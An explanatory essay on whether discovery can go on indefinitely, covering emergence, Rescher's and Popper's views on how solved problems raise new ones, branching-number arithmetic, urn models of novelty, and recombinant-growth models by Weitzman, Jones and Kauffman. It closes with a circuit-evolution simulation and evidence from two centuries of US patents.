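Collison and Nielsen's example of water and rainbows is a case of emergence, in which large collections of simple parts behave in ways that are hard to predict from the parts. Nielsen argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that, because of emergence, finding a theory of everything would not finish physics. Computer science began with its own theory of everything in the 1930s, when Turing, Alonzo Church and others set out how computation works, and researchers have spent about ninety years exploring the consequences. A mathematician once told the computer scientist Donald Knuth to come back when the field had a thousand deep theorems, and decades later Knuth remarked that it clearly had them.

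Nielsen's example from physics is the phases of matter. Schoolchildren learn three (solid, liquid and gas), or sometimes four or five. Physicists have added superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, and superfluids, which flow without friction. They have also added Bose–Einstein condensates, in which very cold atoms share one quantum state, and the quantum Hall states, which electrons form in thin layers under strong magnetic fields. Nielsen expects many more, and thinks physicists will begin to design them. Proteins are another example. Biologists know of hundreds of millions, and still don't fully understand haemoglobin after writing tens of thousands of papers about that protein alone.

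Emergence does not require the set of possibilities to grow. As the early universe cooled, nuclei formed and then atoms, and each stage had kinds of matter that the previous one lacked. But Cortês and colleagues note that in standard physics all these states belong to a single space that never changes. Superconductivity was possible before anyone cooled a metal far enough to see it. Emergence does explain why people who know the laws of physics may still know little about what those laws allow. Palessandro cites proofs that, for certain idealised materials of infinite size, no general procedure can work out the phases from a description of the particles.

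The growing list of phases of matter is good evidence that much remained to be discovered after physicists knew the relevant laws, but weaker evidence about the cost or value of later discoveries. The first Bose–Einstein condensate in a gas, made in 1995, existed less than a millionth of a degree above absolute zero, and quantum Hall states also need extreme cold in most materials. Ice and steam need no laboratory, so the easier phases were found first, as the finite-pool picture would predict. Some later phases have still been valuable, such as the superconductors used in the magnets of hospital MRI scanners.

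Nintil suggests that some fields offer more emergence than others. Biologists can more or less finish describing a single protein in isolation once they know its atoms and the shapes it can fold into, but the number of possible interactions grows enormously when they add other proteins, water, tissues and organs. Particle physicists study simpler things, and Nintil thinks their field has not looked healthy since the discovery of the Higgs boson completed its standard theory. If this is right, most of what remains to be discovered is about complicated things, and the question is whether people can keep finding ones worth studying. Patel asked Nielsen whether there are infinitely many principles as deep as the theory of computation. Nielsen was inclined to think that people keep finding fundamental new ones, but admitted he had only "speculation and instinct" to go on.

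### Designs and functions

The Bekenstein bound counts two objects as different if a measurement could tell them apart, even if they differ only in the position of one atom. Two chairs that differed only in this way would be equally useful to a buyer. People want technologies for their functions, such as lighting a room or curing an infection, and a huge number of designs can perform each function. The number of possible designs could therefore be practically endless even if the number of functions worth having is small.

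Logic alone does not keep the number of possible functions small. If a function is any job that some designs do and others don't, there are 2ᴺ ways to divide N designs into those that do it and those that don't, so even ten designs allow 1,024 functions. Most of these divisions match nothing that anyone wants, and the number that do match something depends on people and their circumstances. Renting out a fish spear is worthwhile only where people fish and keep agreements, and a change in law or habit can make an old object valuable without any new physics. Kauffman's argument is most persuasive here, because nobody could tell from a list of physical states which of them people will come to want.

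Physics often limits how well any design can perform a given function. A lamp can produce at most 683 lumens of visible light per watt of electricity, and only if the light is pure green. Good white LEDs already produce about 200, so engineers can improve their efficiency by a factor of three at most, however many lamp designs they have yet to try. A civilisation could therefore reach what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls technological maturity, in which it has nearly all the capabilities it could ever attain, even if it had built almost none of the possible designs.

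Novels and films are less limited in this way. Nintil expects writers and directors to keep recombining plots and characters for millennia, and audiences to keep enjoying the results even when they resemble earlier work. A reader may want another novel simply because they haven't read it, whereas a hospital wants another antibiotic only if it does something the existing ones don't. But bacteria evolve resistance, so chemists may have to keep finding new drugs to do the same job.

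## How solved problems raise new ones

Researchers can only work on problems they can state. In the generative picture, solving one problem lets them state others, so they don't run out of work. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1783 that every answer drawn from experience "begets a fresh question." He expected discovery in mathematics and natural science to go on forever, but thought philosophers could finish his own subject, metaphysics.

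The philosopher Nicholas Rescher turned Kant's remark into a principle of question propagation. Every question takes something for granted. For example, nobody can ask how quickly californium decays without knowing that some atoms decay. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, he held that each answer supplies the assumption behind at least one new question, so scientific inquiry never ends. In *The problem of future knowledge*, Rescher (2012) notes that people in the ancient world knew swords well but could not have asked whether a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity, because they had neither concept.

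Rescher also thinks nobody can estimate how much knowledge is left to discover. Geologists can estimate the remaining gold or oil because they know the size of the Earth, but scientists have no comparable total for knowledge. Even if they had answered every question they could think of, there might be others they had failed to imagine.

The history of science supports the principle that solved problems raise new ones, but does not prove it. Discoveries also remove questions. When physicists gave up the ether, the substance they had thought carried light waves, they stopped asking what it was made of.

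Popper (1972), in *Objective Knowledge*, describes the growth of theories in four steps:

P1 → TT → EE → P2

Researchers start with a problem, propose a tentative theory and try to eliminate its errors, which usually leaves them with a new problem. Darwin's theory of natural selection is an example. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected that if children blend their parents' traits, a useful new trait will be diluted in each generation until too little of it remains for selection to favor. Biologists then had to explain how traits pass down undiluted, and they did so with genetics.

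Popper also applied the scheme to evolution. A species that solves the problem of reproducing may find that parents and offspring crowd one another, and it may solve that problem by scattering its young. Popper judged progress by how much deeper and less expected the new problem is than the old one. If the new problem is only the old one in disguise, the theory has just shifted the difficulty. He wrote that solved problems "tend to beget problem-children," which is a weaker claim than Rescher's that every answer leads to another question.

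The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper, goes further than either of them. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that problems are inevitable, because solutions create new ones, but soluble, because people with the right knowledge can do anything the laws of physics allow. He concludes that the growth of knowledge has no limit and that people will always be near its beginning. But a problem that would take a million researchers a thousand years is also soluble in this sense, so his argument doesn't establish how much work further progress will take.

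### Devices that need other devices

Technologies raise practical problems too. The economist W. Brian Arthur argued in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that devices create needs for further devices. Cars needed paved roads, petrol stations and repair shops, and petrol needed refineries and new sources of oil.

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg explained in a 1969 article that when engineers improve one part of a system, another part becomes the bottleneck, and inventors turn to that. In the British textile industry, the flying shuttle let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. Inventors responded with spinning machines, which produced so much yarn that weaving became the bottleneck, and this encouraged work on the power loom.

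Mokyr, writing on VoxEU, adds that technology "bites back," a phrase he takes from the historian Edward Tenner. Solving one problem disturbs something else and creates another need, so Mokyr thinks the demand for new technology sustains itself.

Nitrogen fertiliser shows how solving one problem can raise others. Crops need nitrogen, but most cannot use it in the form found in air. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber showed how to combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, which manufacturers can turn into fertiliser. His method used a catalyst of osmium, one of the rarest metals on Earth, so chemists at the company BASF ran thousands of tests to find a cheaper one, based on iron. BASF's engineers, led by Carl Bosch, also found that hot hydrogen at high pressure made their steel reactors brittle until they burst. Bosch solved this by lining the reactors with soft iron, and factory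 production began in 1913.

The new fertiliser helped farmers feed a much larger population. But Mokyr notes that nitrates from fertiliser now pollute groundwater and cause algae to spread in lakes and seas. He suggests that genetic engineers may solve this with crops that make their own nitrogen compounds. Those crops may cause new problems too.

### Counting the new problems

Whether such sequences continue depends on the branching number, b, which is the average number of new workable problems that each solved problem opens. A problem is workable if somebody has the means to attempt it.

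Suppose researchers start with N problems and solve them all. This opens N × b new problems, and solving those opens N × b² more. The total is

N + Nb + Nb² + Nb³ + …

If b is constant and below 1, this sum equals N/(1 − b). If b is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. The table shows what happens when researchers start with 100 problems.

| b | Problems open after ten rounds | Problems ever solved |
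|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | fewer than 1 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 90 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 259 | no limit |

If nine solutions in ten open exactly one new problem each and the tenth opens none, the average number of new problems per solution, b, is 0.9. Research then ends once researchers have solved ten times the original number of problems. So it matters whether every answer raises a new question or only most do. Rescher's principle implies that b is at least 1, provided that the new questions are workable. Popper's weaker claim allows b to be above or below 1.

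We may not be able to tell from history whether the branching number, b, is below 1. If researchers start with 100 open problems, after ten rounds they will have about 90 if b is 0.99 and 100 if b is 1, although at 0.99 they will eventually run out. The branching number may also change. If b is 1.1 for twenty rounds, 100 problems grow to 673. If b then falls to 0.9 and stays there, researchers will solve only about 6,700 more problems, including those 673. When b fell, they would have more open problems than ever before and no obvious sign that the supply had become finite.

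Research can end even if each solution raises more than one new problem, because some problems are never solved. Suppose each solution raises 1.2 problems on average, but a quarter of them go unsolved because researchers lose interest or a change of theory makes them meaningless. Each solved problem then leads to an average of only 0.9 further solved problems, so research eventually ends.

Because b is an average, a field can also die out through bad luck. Suppose each solved problem has a 60 percent chance of opening two new ones and otherwise opens none, so that b is 1.2. A field that starts with one problem still dies out two times in three, while one that starts with ten dies out less than 2 percent of the time. If the number of new problems varies in this way and b is exactly 1, a field is certain to die out eventually. The average total is still infinite, because a few fields last so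 long that they outweigh all the others.

Nobody has measured b for science as a whole, partly because a solution in one field may open problems in another. A problem may also depend on several earlier solutions, especially where researchers combine ideas from different fields, so crediting each solution in full would overestimate b.

### An urn that gains new colours

The branching calculation assumes that researchers go straight from each solved problem to the new ones, but people spend much of their time on things they already know. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) includes this return to the familiar in a model of the adjacent possible, Kauffman's term for everything one step away from what already exists. Online video sharing, for example, was outside the adjacent possible when connections carried only 14.4 kilobits a second, and entered it as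 they got faster.

In the model, an urn holds balls of different colours, which could stand for words, songs or inventions. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour, and puts it back with ρ (rho) extra balls of the same colour. If nobody has drawn that colour before, they also add ν + 1 balls (ν is nu), each in a different colour new to the urn. The extra copies represent people's tendency to return to what they know, and the new colours represent the possibilities that a novelty opens up.

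Suppose ρ is 2, ν is 1, and the urn starts with a red, a blue and a green ball. Someone draws red, returns it with two more red balls, and adds a yellow and a purple one. The urn now holds seven balls, four of them in colours that nobody has drawn, so the chance of drawing a new colour next is 4/7. If the next ball is red again, two more red balls go in and the chance falls to 4/9.

In general, each novelty uses up one undrawn colour and adds ν + 1 others, so the number of undrawn colours rises by ν. If the urn started with N₀ balls, and n draws have produced D different colours, the chance that the next draw is new is

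(N₀ + νD) / (N₀ + ρn + (ν + 1)D)

When ν is smaller than ρ, the extra copies eventually make up most of the urn, and the chance of drawing a new colour approaches νD/ρn. The number of different colours drawn then grows in proportion to n^(ν/ρ). In the example, the exponent is ½, so doubling the number of colours takes about four times as many draws. When ν is larger than ρ, the number of colours grows in proportion to n, and a fixed share of draws continues to produce new colours. With ν at 3 and ρ at 1, that share is one half. When ν and ρ are equal, growth is slightly slower than proportional.

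The example has a branching number of 2, because each new colour brings in two others, yet new colours are drawn less often as time goes on. By the ten-thousandth draw, the chance of a new colour is only about a tenth of what it was at the hundredth. The undrawn colours keep increasing, but the familiar ones increase faster. The set of possibilities can therefore grow even as finding something new becomes harder.

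The new possibilities still make a large difference. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) contrasts this urn with an earlier one, which Hoppe designed to represent genetic mutation. New colours appear in Hoppe's urn too, but drawing one does not add others, and the number of colours grows only as the logarithm of the number of draws. Going from a thousand draws to a million roughly doubles the number of colours in Hoppe's urn, but multiplies it by about 32 in the example with an exponent of ½.

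Tria and colleagues compared their model with records of words in texts, songs that people played online, tags that users attached to files and photographs, and edits to Wikipedia pages. In all four, the number of different items grew as a power of the length of the record, with an exponent below 1, so novelties became rarer over time. Related items, such as songs by the same writer, were also more tightly clustered than in a randomly shuffled copy of the record. The basic urn doesn't produce such clusters, but a second version does, because each draw makes related colours more likely to come next.

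None of these records is about inventions, and in most of them a novelty is often new only to one person, such as a song already in the catalogue that a listener plays for the first time. Drawing words at random from a large fixed vocabulary, in which a few words are common and most are rare, can produce a similar growth curve. Tria and colleagues acknowledge that their data record what people did, not all the possibilities that each novelty opened. Their results are consistent with the view that discoveries create new possibilities, but a fixed stock could also explain much of the evidence.

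### Whether more questions mean more progress

A branching number of 1 or more guarantees further questions, but they may be as trivial as the endless series of theorems that 2 is larger than 1, 3 is larger than 2, and so on. Popper would say that each new problem in such a series hardly differs from the one before.

The nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that later scientific discoveries are generally less valuable than earlier ones. Rescher quotes Peirce's comparison of the early chemist William Wollaston, who made major discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, with the thousand chemists of Peirce's own day, who had elaborate equipment but discovered nothing as interesting. Rescher replies that scientists keep replacing their basic concepts, so later discoveries are more than small corrections to earlier ones. This is a good reason to think later discoveries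 can be as important as Wollaston's. But Peirce was also comparing one chemist with a thousand, and Rescher's reply doesn't show that each chemist still achieves as much.

Solving a new problem may only repair damage that an earlier invention caused. Suppose an invention brings benefits worth 100 and causes damage worth 30. A second invention repairs that damage but causes new damage worth 9, a third repairs that but causes damage worth 2.7, and so on. The net benefit rises from 70 to 91 to 97.3, but it never reaches 100. This is a weakness in Mokyr's argument, because technology that causes new problems may create an endless demand for inventions without raising living standards beyond a fixed limit.

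Solving a problem can have benefits far beyond the problem itself. As miners dug deeper, flooding got worse, and Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped the water out. Later engineers used steam to power factories, trains and ships. Mokyr notes on VoxEU that in the nineteenth century the steam engine contributed more to the physics of energy than physics did to the engine. Nobody could have known from what looked like a maintenance problem that solving it would lead to new industries and a new branch of science.

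Even valuable new problems may cost more to solve than the old ones. Rescher held that questions never run out but that each further advance costs more. Rescher (1996) explains why in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*. People first studied nature at the temperatures, pressures and energies they live with, where their senses were often enough. To find new phenomena, they have to go further from these conditions, which takes more powerful equipment. Each generation of equipment allows a limited number of major discoveries before scientists need a better one. Progress becomes especially expensive near physical limits such as absolute zero. In *Priceless Knowledge?*, Rescher concludes that what people can afford will limit natural science, even though there is no limit in theory.

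According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rescher also proposed a formula for these diminishing returns, in which knowledge grows as the logarithm of the available information. If going from a thousand items of information to ten thousand adds one unit of knowledge, adding the next unit requires reaching a hundred thousand. When information grows exponentially, knowledge therefore grows by only a constant amount each year.

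An example shows how endless questions can lead to a formula of this kind. Suppose the first problem costs one year's research budget, and each solved problem opens exactly one new problem that costs 10 percent more to solve. If the budget never changes, researchers will solve 25 problems in the first hundred years and only 23 more in the following nine hundred. They always have a problem to work on, but they solve problems more and more slowly. If the budget instead grows by 10 percent a year, they can solve one problem every year.

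Whether solving one problem a year is enough depends on how much each solution raises output. If each raises it by the same percentage, the growing budget produces exponential growth, much as in Bloom and colleagues' figures for computer chips.

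## Growth by combining existing ideas

If new ideas are combinations of old ones, a process economists call recombination, the branching number should rise as ideas accumulate, because each new idea can combine with every idea that already exists. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, a wine press and advances in metalworking.

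The number of possible combinations grows very quickly because each new ingredient doubles it. A cook who can include or leave out each of N ingredients has 2ᴺ possible dishes, counting the empty plate. Three ingredients allow 8 dishes, 20 allow about a million, and 266 allow about 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* notes that the US patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 detailed categories. If each category counts as one ingredient, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

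People could never test more than a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of existing ideas, so the speed of progress depends on how many they can test and how many of those are useful.

### Weitzman's limit on testing

Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) compares research to crossing existing plant varieties to get better ones. In his model, researchers pair two existing ideas and spend money finding out whether they work together. If they do, the result is a new idea, which researchers can pair with all the others. Edison, for example, tried thousands of filament materials in his light bulb before one worked, and other inventors then used the bulb in desk lamps and headlights.

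*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the model with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs, and assumes that 1 percent of pairs work. The table continues the example, with numbers rounded down.

| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | New ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
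| 5 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 6 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

The number of ideas grows by 40 to 50 percent a round for the first three rounds, which looks like ordinary exponential growth. In round 5 alone, it grows more than ninefold. At the start, each new idea leads to about 1 more, because it can pair with 100 others and 1 percent of those pairs work. This branching number rises to about 19 when there are 1,871 ideas.

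Now suppose that each test costs $1 million. The United States produced about $21 trillion of goods and services in 2020, enough to pay for 21 million tests if Americans spent their whole income on research. They could afford every test in round 5 with less than a tenth of that income, but the tests in round 6 would cost seven times their whole income. From then on, growth depends on how much money people put into testing rather than on the number of untested pairs. If they reinvest a steady share of what earlier ideas earn, growth settles at a constant percentage. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to generate ideas than by their ability to "process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form."

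This conclusion supports the view that technological progress creates new possible discoveries, but it doesn't settle how much effort those discoveries take. Growth stays steady only if the share of idea pairs that yield a useful new idea stays the same. If ideas become harder to combine, growth can stop even though a vast number of pairs remain untested.

The economist George Akerlof reportedly raised a similar doubt at a seminar where fellow economist Paul Romer was presenting early calculations of this kind. Akerlof accepted that the number of combinations was huge, but asked, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!" A high failure rate does not by itself prevent explosive growth, since 99 pairs in 100 already fail in the example. The objection is much stronger if the failure rate rises as ideas accumulate. Suppose 1 percent of pairs work when there are 100 ideas, 0.1 percent when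 there are 1,000, and so on in proportion. Then each new idea combines successfully with only about one other, however many exist, and the first four rounds produce 49, 40, 35 and 32 new ideas.

### How quickly the best recipe improves

In Weitzman's model, an idea either works or doesn't. But the light bulb was valuable because it was better than the candle, and a second source of light no better than the bulb would have added little. Jones therefore gives each combination, or recipe, a productivity drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Producers use the best recipe that anyone has tried, so growth depends on how quickly the best recipe improves as the number of recipes tried, K, increases.

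Each new recipe is less likely to set a record than the one before. If researchers have tried K recipes and try one more, each of the K + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the newest one is best is 1/(K + 1), or about 1/K. For the same reason, if the climate isn't changing, the chance that today is the hottest day on record falls as the record gets longer.

Jones proves a more precise version. Let F̄(x) be the chance that a random recipe has a productivity above x, and let Z be the highest productivity among the K recipes tried. The chance that all K fall below x is (1 − F̄(x))ᴷ. If x is a level that a single recipe beats with chance m/K, this equals (1 − m/K)ᴷ, which approaches e^(−m) as K grows. It follows that K × F̄(Z) varies randomly around an average of 1, however many recipes researchers have tried:

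F̄(Z) ≈ 1/K

After a million tries, the chance that the next recipe beats the best so far is about one in a million, and there is only a 5 percent probability that this chance is more than three in a million. This holds for any continuous distribution, as long as the draws are independent. The distribution affects how much a record-breaking recipe improves on the old record.

Samuel Kortum worked out the case of a fat-tailed distribution in 1997. In a fat tail, extreme values are rare but can be far larger than anything seen before, as with personal fortunes. Kortum used the Pareto distribution, in which F̄(x) = x^(−β). Setting this equal to 1/K gives

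Z ≈ K^(1/β)

If β is 2, researchers double the best productivity by trying four times as many recipes. When the number tried grows by a constant percentage each year, productivity also grows by a constant percentage. This works because, whatever the current record, one in four recipes that break it at least doubles it.

In a thin-tailed distribution, successes are small compared with the record. Adult heights have a thin tail, and nobody expects to meet a person twice as tall as the tallest ever measured. The simplest example is the exponential distribution, in which F̄(x) = e^(−θx). Setting this equal to 1/K gives

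Z ≈ (ln K)/θ

Each doubling of the number of recipes tried now adds the same amount, (ln 2)/θ, to productivity. If that number grows exponentially, productivity therefore grows linearly, and its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

Jones's main result is that combinations can make up for the thin tail. If researchers try every recipe that N ingredients allow, K is 2ᴺ, its logarithm is N × ln 2, and

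Z ≈ N × (ln 2)/θ

Productivity is now proportional to the number of ingredients, N. Suppose, for example, that half of all recipes have a productivity above 1, a quarter above 2, an eighth above 3, and so on. Then the best recipe has a productivity of about N. The table compares researchers who add ten ingredients each generation with researchers who double the number of ingredients.

| Generation | Adding ten: recipes | Adding ten: best productivity | Doubling: recipes | Doubling: best productivity |
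|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 10 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.0 million | 20 | 1.0 million | 20 |
| 2 | 1.1 billion | 30 | 1.1 trillion | 40 |
| 3 | 1.1 trillion | 40 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 80 |
| 4 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 50 | 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 160 |

If researchers add ten ingredients each generation, the number of recipes grows about a thousandfold each time, yet productivity growth slows from 100 percent to 50, 33 and then 25 percent. Exponential productivity growth requires the number of ingredients, N, to grow exponentially, even though N ingredients make 2ᴺ recipes.

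In the full model, researchers add ingredients according to the same kind of equation economists use for technology, with N in place of A. When φ is below 1, N keeps growing exponentially only if the number of researchers does. If λ is 1 and φ is 0, for example, 4 percent more researchers each year means 4 percent more ingredients each year. Growth therefore still depends on ever more research, even when new ideas come from combining existing ones.

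Growth also depends on how thin the tail of the productivity distribution is. With a normal distribution, or bell curve, productivity grows only half as fast as the number of ingredients. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve instead, the tail is fatter and growth accelerates without limit. With the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for lifespans, the tail is so thin that productivity grows only in a straight line even when the number of ingredients grows exponentially. Jones points out that many standard distributions have the kind of thin tail that produces steady growth, but nobody has measured the distribution for real technologies.

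A ceiling on productivity would stop growth. If productivity is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the rule that F̄(Z) is about 1/K still holds, but 1,024 recipes are enough to bring the best one within about 0.1 percent of the maximum, and further ingredients add almost nothing. Lamps have a physical ceiling of this kind. Jones's model has a fixed range of products, so growth in it has to come from making those products ever more productively. In reality, people may get past the ceiling on one product by inventing a different kind of product.

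Jones's model combines parts of both pictures. The distribution of recipes never changes, and better recipes are always rarer, as defenders of the finite-pool picture would expect. But each discovery can become an ingredient in later ones, so nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors.

### Whether researchers can search so many recipes

Researchers in Weitzman's model pay for each test, while those in Jones's evaluate every recipe that a new ingredient allows without paying for each one. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains that if every recipe cost money to evaluate, the number tried could grow only as fast as research budgets. If budgets grew exponentially and the distribution of recipe productivity had a thin tail, productivity growth would slow down.

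Jones replies that perhaps only good ideas take time to evaluate, since a cook can reject chicken ice cream at once. Chess grandmasters often find the best move despite the enormous number of possible continuations. The mathematician Henri Poincaré similarly wrote that useless combinations hardly ever enter an inventor's mind. In a simple version of the model, the number of record-breaking recipes per researcher stays constant, so the ideas that deserve attention would not overwhelm anyone.

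However, this reply is hard to reconcile with the assumption that recipes are independent draws. A cook can reject chicken ice cream without tasting it because similar dishes were bad. If the draws were independent, the cook could learn nothing about one dish from trying another. And if similar recipes tend to be similarly good, a million variations on chicken ice cream aren't a million separate chances of success. Jones leaves correlated recipes to future work, but expects the result to hold if the correlation falls quickly as recipes become less alike.

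Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl built a model in which researchers get worse at sorting through combinations of ideas as the number of combinations grows. Progress slows in their model but never stops. They doubt that artificial intelligence could remove the problem permanently. AI might search sets of combinations too large for people, but each new idea doubles the set, so at some point it would be too large for even the best system. They still expect AI to help researchers by finding useful knowledge in other fields.

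### Explosive growth and obsolescence

Kauffman turned his idea of the adjacent possible into an equation with no limit on testing. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation* (TAP stands for the theory of the adjacent possible), write it as

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ C(Mₜ, i)

Here Mₜ is the number of objects, such as tools or species, at step t, and μ is the share that disappears at each step. C(Mₜ, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the objects, and αᵢ is the fraction of those choices that produce something new. The sum covers combinations of every size, from pairs up to the whole collection.

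When new objects come from combining existing ones, a lower success rate delays explosive growth but doesn't prevent it. If every combination works and nothing disappears, two objects become 3, then 7, then 127, and then about 10³⁸. If only 1 percent of combinations work, the number of objects stays low for a long time and explodes after about 85 steps. At 0.01 percent, the explosion comes after about 7,800 steps.

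The explosion happens because each new object at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so the next object takes at most half as long to appear. If the first takes a year, the second takes at most six months and the third at most three months. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, the number of objects becomes infinite within two years. This happens only if time is continuous. If the number is calculated in separate time steps, it is finite after every step, although it soon becomes too large to write out.

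Losing some objects at each step can delay the explosion, but losing too many wipes out the collection. A collection that starts with two objects and has a 1 percent success rate shrinks to nothing if more than 0.5 percent of it disappears at each step. If 0.49 percent disappears, it explodes after 327 steps, compared with 85 when nothing is lost. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, proved that a version of the model with random gains and losses is certain either to explode or to die out.

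Steel and colleagues propose that the model explains the history of tools. Our ancestors had perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago and several hundred by the end of the last ice age, while people today have billions of different products. Both this model and Weitzman's produce a long, slow start followed by a sudden rise, but Weitzman's also explains why income per person has grown steadily rather than explosively since 1870.

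Fitting explosive curves to data has produced some poor forecasts. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) describes a 1960 paper in which extrapolated world population became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population is a little over eight billion, and its growth rate has been falling since the 1960s. Bellina and colleagues argue that such infinities come from treating separate events as a continuous flow, and they advise against using them for long-range prediction.

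Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, asked what could prevent the explosion. They started with a simple model in which any two inventions can combine, so the rate of invention is proportional to the square of the number of inventions, N:

dN/dt = μN²

Here μ measures how often pairs combine. Each doubling takes half as long as the last. If going from 100 inventions to 200 takes a century, going from 200 to 400 takes fifty years, and the number becomes infinite after two centuries. A curve of this kind fitted to US patents since 1980 reaches infinity in 2027. The choice of period matters a lot, since Bellina and colleagues fit patents since 1900 with an ordinary exponential curve.

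Solé and colleagues then let inventions become obsolete. If each new invention reduces the chance of reusing any older one by the same small fraction, γ, the old ones together are worth no more than 1/γ new ones, however many accumulate. With γ at two in a million, that limit is 500,000. Once the usable stock stops growing, so does the number of usable pairs, and inventions arrive at a constant rate. Losses cannot keep the rate constant in the TAP equation, but obsolescence can here because older inventions become obsolete faster when people invent faster.

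The explosion can return if inventions become obsolete more gradually. Solé and colleagues also studied a version in which the usable stock keeps growing, but more slowly than the total. If the usable stock grows as the square root of the total number of inventions, combining inventions in pairs produces exponential growth, while combining them in threes produces an explosion.

Patent data suggest that technologies stay useful for a long time. Jones cites a study by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas which found that more than 80 percent of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. Obsolescence seems less likely to slow growth than Weitzman's limit on testing. But such studies use broad categories, and inventors can keep using a kind of technology after forgetting most of the individual inventions in it.

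### Building complicated circuits from simple ones

Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tested whether random combination could produce anything complicated. Their simulation, described in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004), used logic circuits, whose behaviour a computer can check exactly. They began with a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise, and a list of needs, such as comparing two numbers or adding them.

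At each step, the program chose up to 12 existing components and wired them together at random. It kept a new circuit if it came closer to meeting a need than any existing circuit, or did the same job with fewer parts. Each circuit it kept became a component for later ones. When a better circuit replaced an old one, circuits that had been useful only as parts of the old one could disappear too, sometimes many at once.

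Given a list of needs chosen to lead towards addition, the program took at most 64,000 steps to build a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. Such a circuit has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and more than 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ different functions have that many inputs and outputs. Only one of them is addition, so blind search would have had practically no chance of finding it. The program succeeded because it first built circuits for simpler needs and then combined them.

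In *An Experiment in Evolution*, Arthur describes long periods in which little happened, followed by bursts of invention. A full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carried digit, might appear after 32,000 steps, and circuits for adding longer numbers would soon follow. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the list of needs, the program did not produce even a circuit for adding two-digit binary numbers in a million steps.

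The simulation is a partial answer to Akerlof's objection. Inventors don't have to search through every useless combination, such as chicken ice cream, if useful intermediate inventions lead them to the complicated ones. But Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs themselves and never changed it, so the simulation cannot show whether technology creates enough new needs to keep progress going. Addition is also an unusually orderly task, because people can add longer numbers by repeating the same operation. When the needs were random functions with no such pattern, the program often couldn't meet them. Real technology will resemble the successful runs only if difficult inventions can be built from simpler ones that are useful themselves.

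In *The mathematical structure of innovation*, Fink and Teimouri (2019) used English words, cooking recipes and combinations of medicines to study which groups of components would be worth treating as a single new component, much as a child might glue together Lego wheels and axles. Gluing the right pieces makes it easier to finish toys, but gluing too many leaves the child short of ordinary bricks. Of about 65 million groups of up to five ingredients that appear together in recipes, only 9,839 were worth turning into new components, and about 97 percent of those were already complete recipes.

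This fits Arthur's view that technologies consist of other working technologies. It also means the number of useful ingredients may grow much more slowly than the number of inventions. However, the proportion of groups worth turning into components varied widely; in combinations of medicines, it was 1,381 of 3,130. Fink and Teimouri analysed lists of finished products, which don't record the order of invention.

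### Two centuries of patents

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) measured recombination in US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new, choosing from about 161,000 codes. A new code indicates a new kind of technology, while a new set of existing codes indicates a new combination.

Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations rose together. After that, new codes became much less common, while the numbers of patents and combinations kept growing. Throughout the two centuries, about 60 percent of patents introduced a new combination and the rest reused an old one. The share of patents with only one code fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 percent.

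This is good evidence that inventors can keep finding new combinations for more than a century after new kinds of technology become rarer, but much weaker evidence that progress continues at the same pace. With 161,000 codes there are about 13 billion possible pairs alone, so a new set of codes is easy to find. Patents also receive codes whether the invention changes an industry or nobody ever uses it. Youn and colleagues give an espresso-making toothbrush as an example of a combination that wouldn't be very useful.

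The mix of combinations has also changed. Youn and colleagues call a combination narrow if all its codes belong to the same broad class of technology. Narrow combinations made up about half of the total before 1930, fell to about 30 percent in the decades after the Second World War, and have risen back to about half since 1970. Over half of all US patents date from after 1980, so much of the recent growth in patenting has come from combining closely related technologies.

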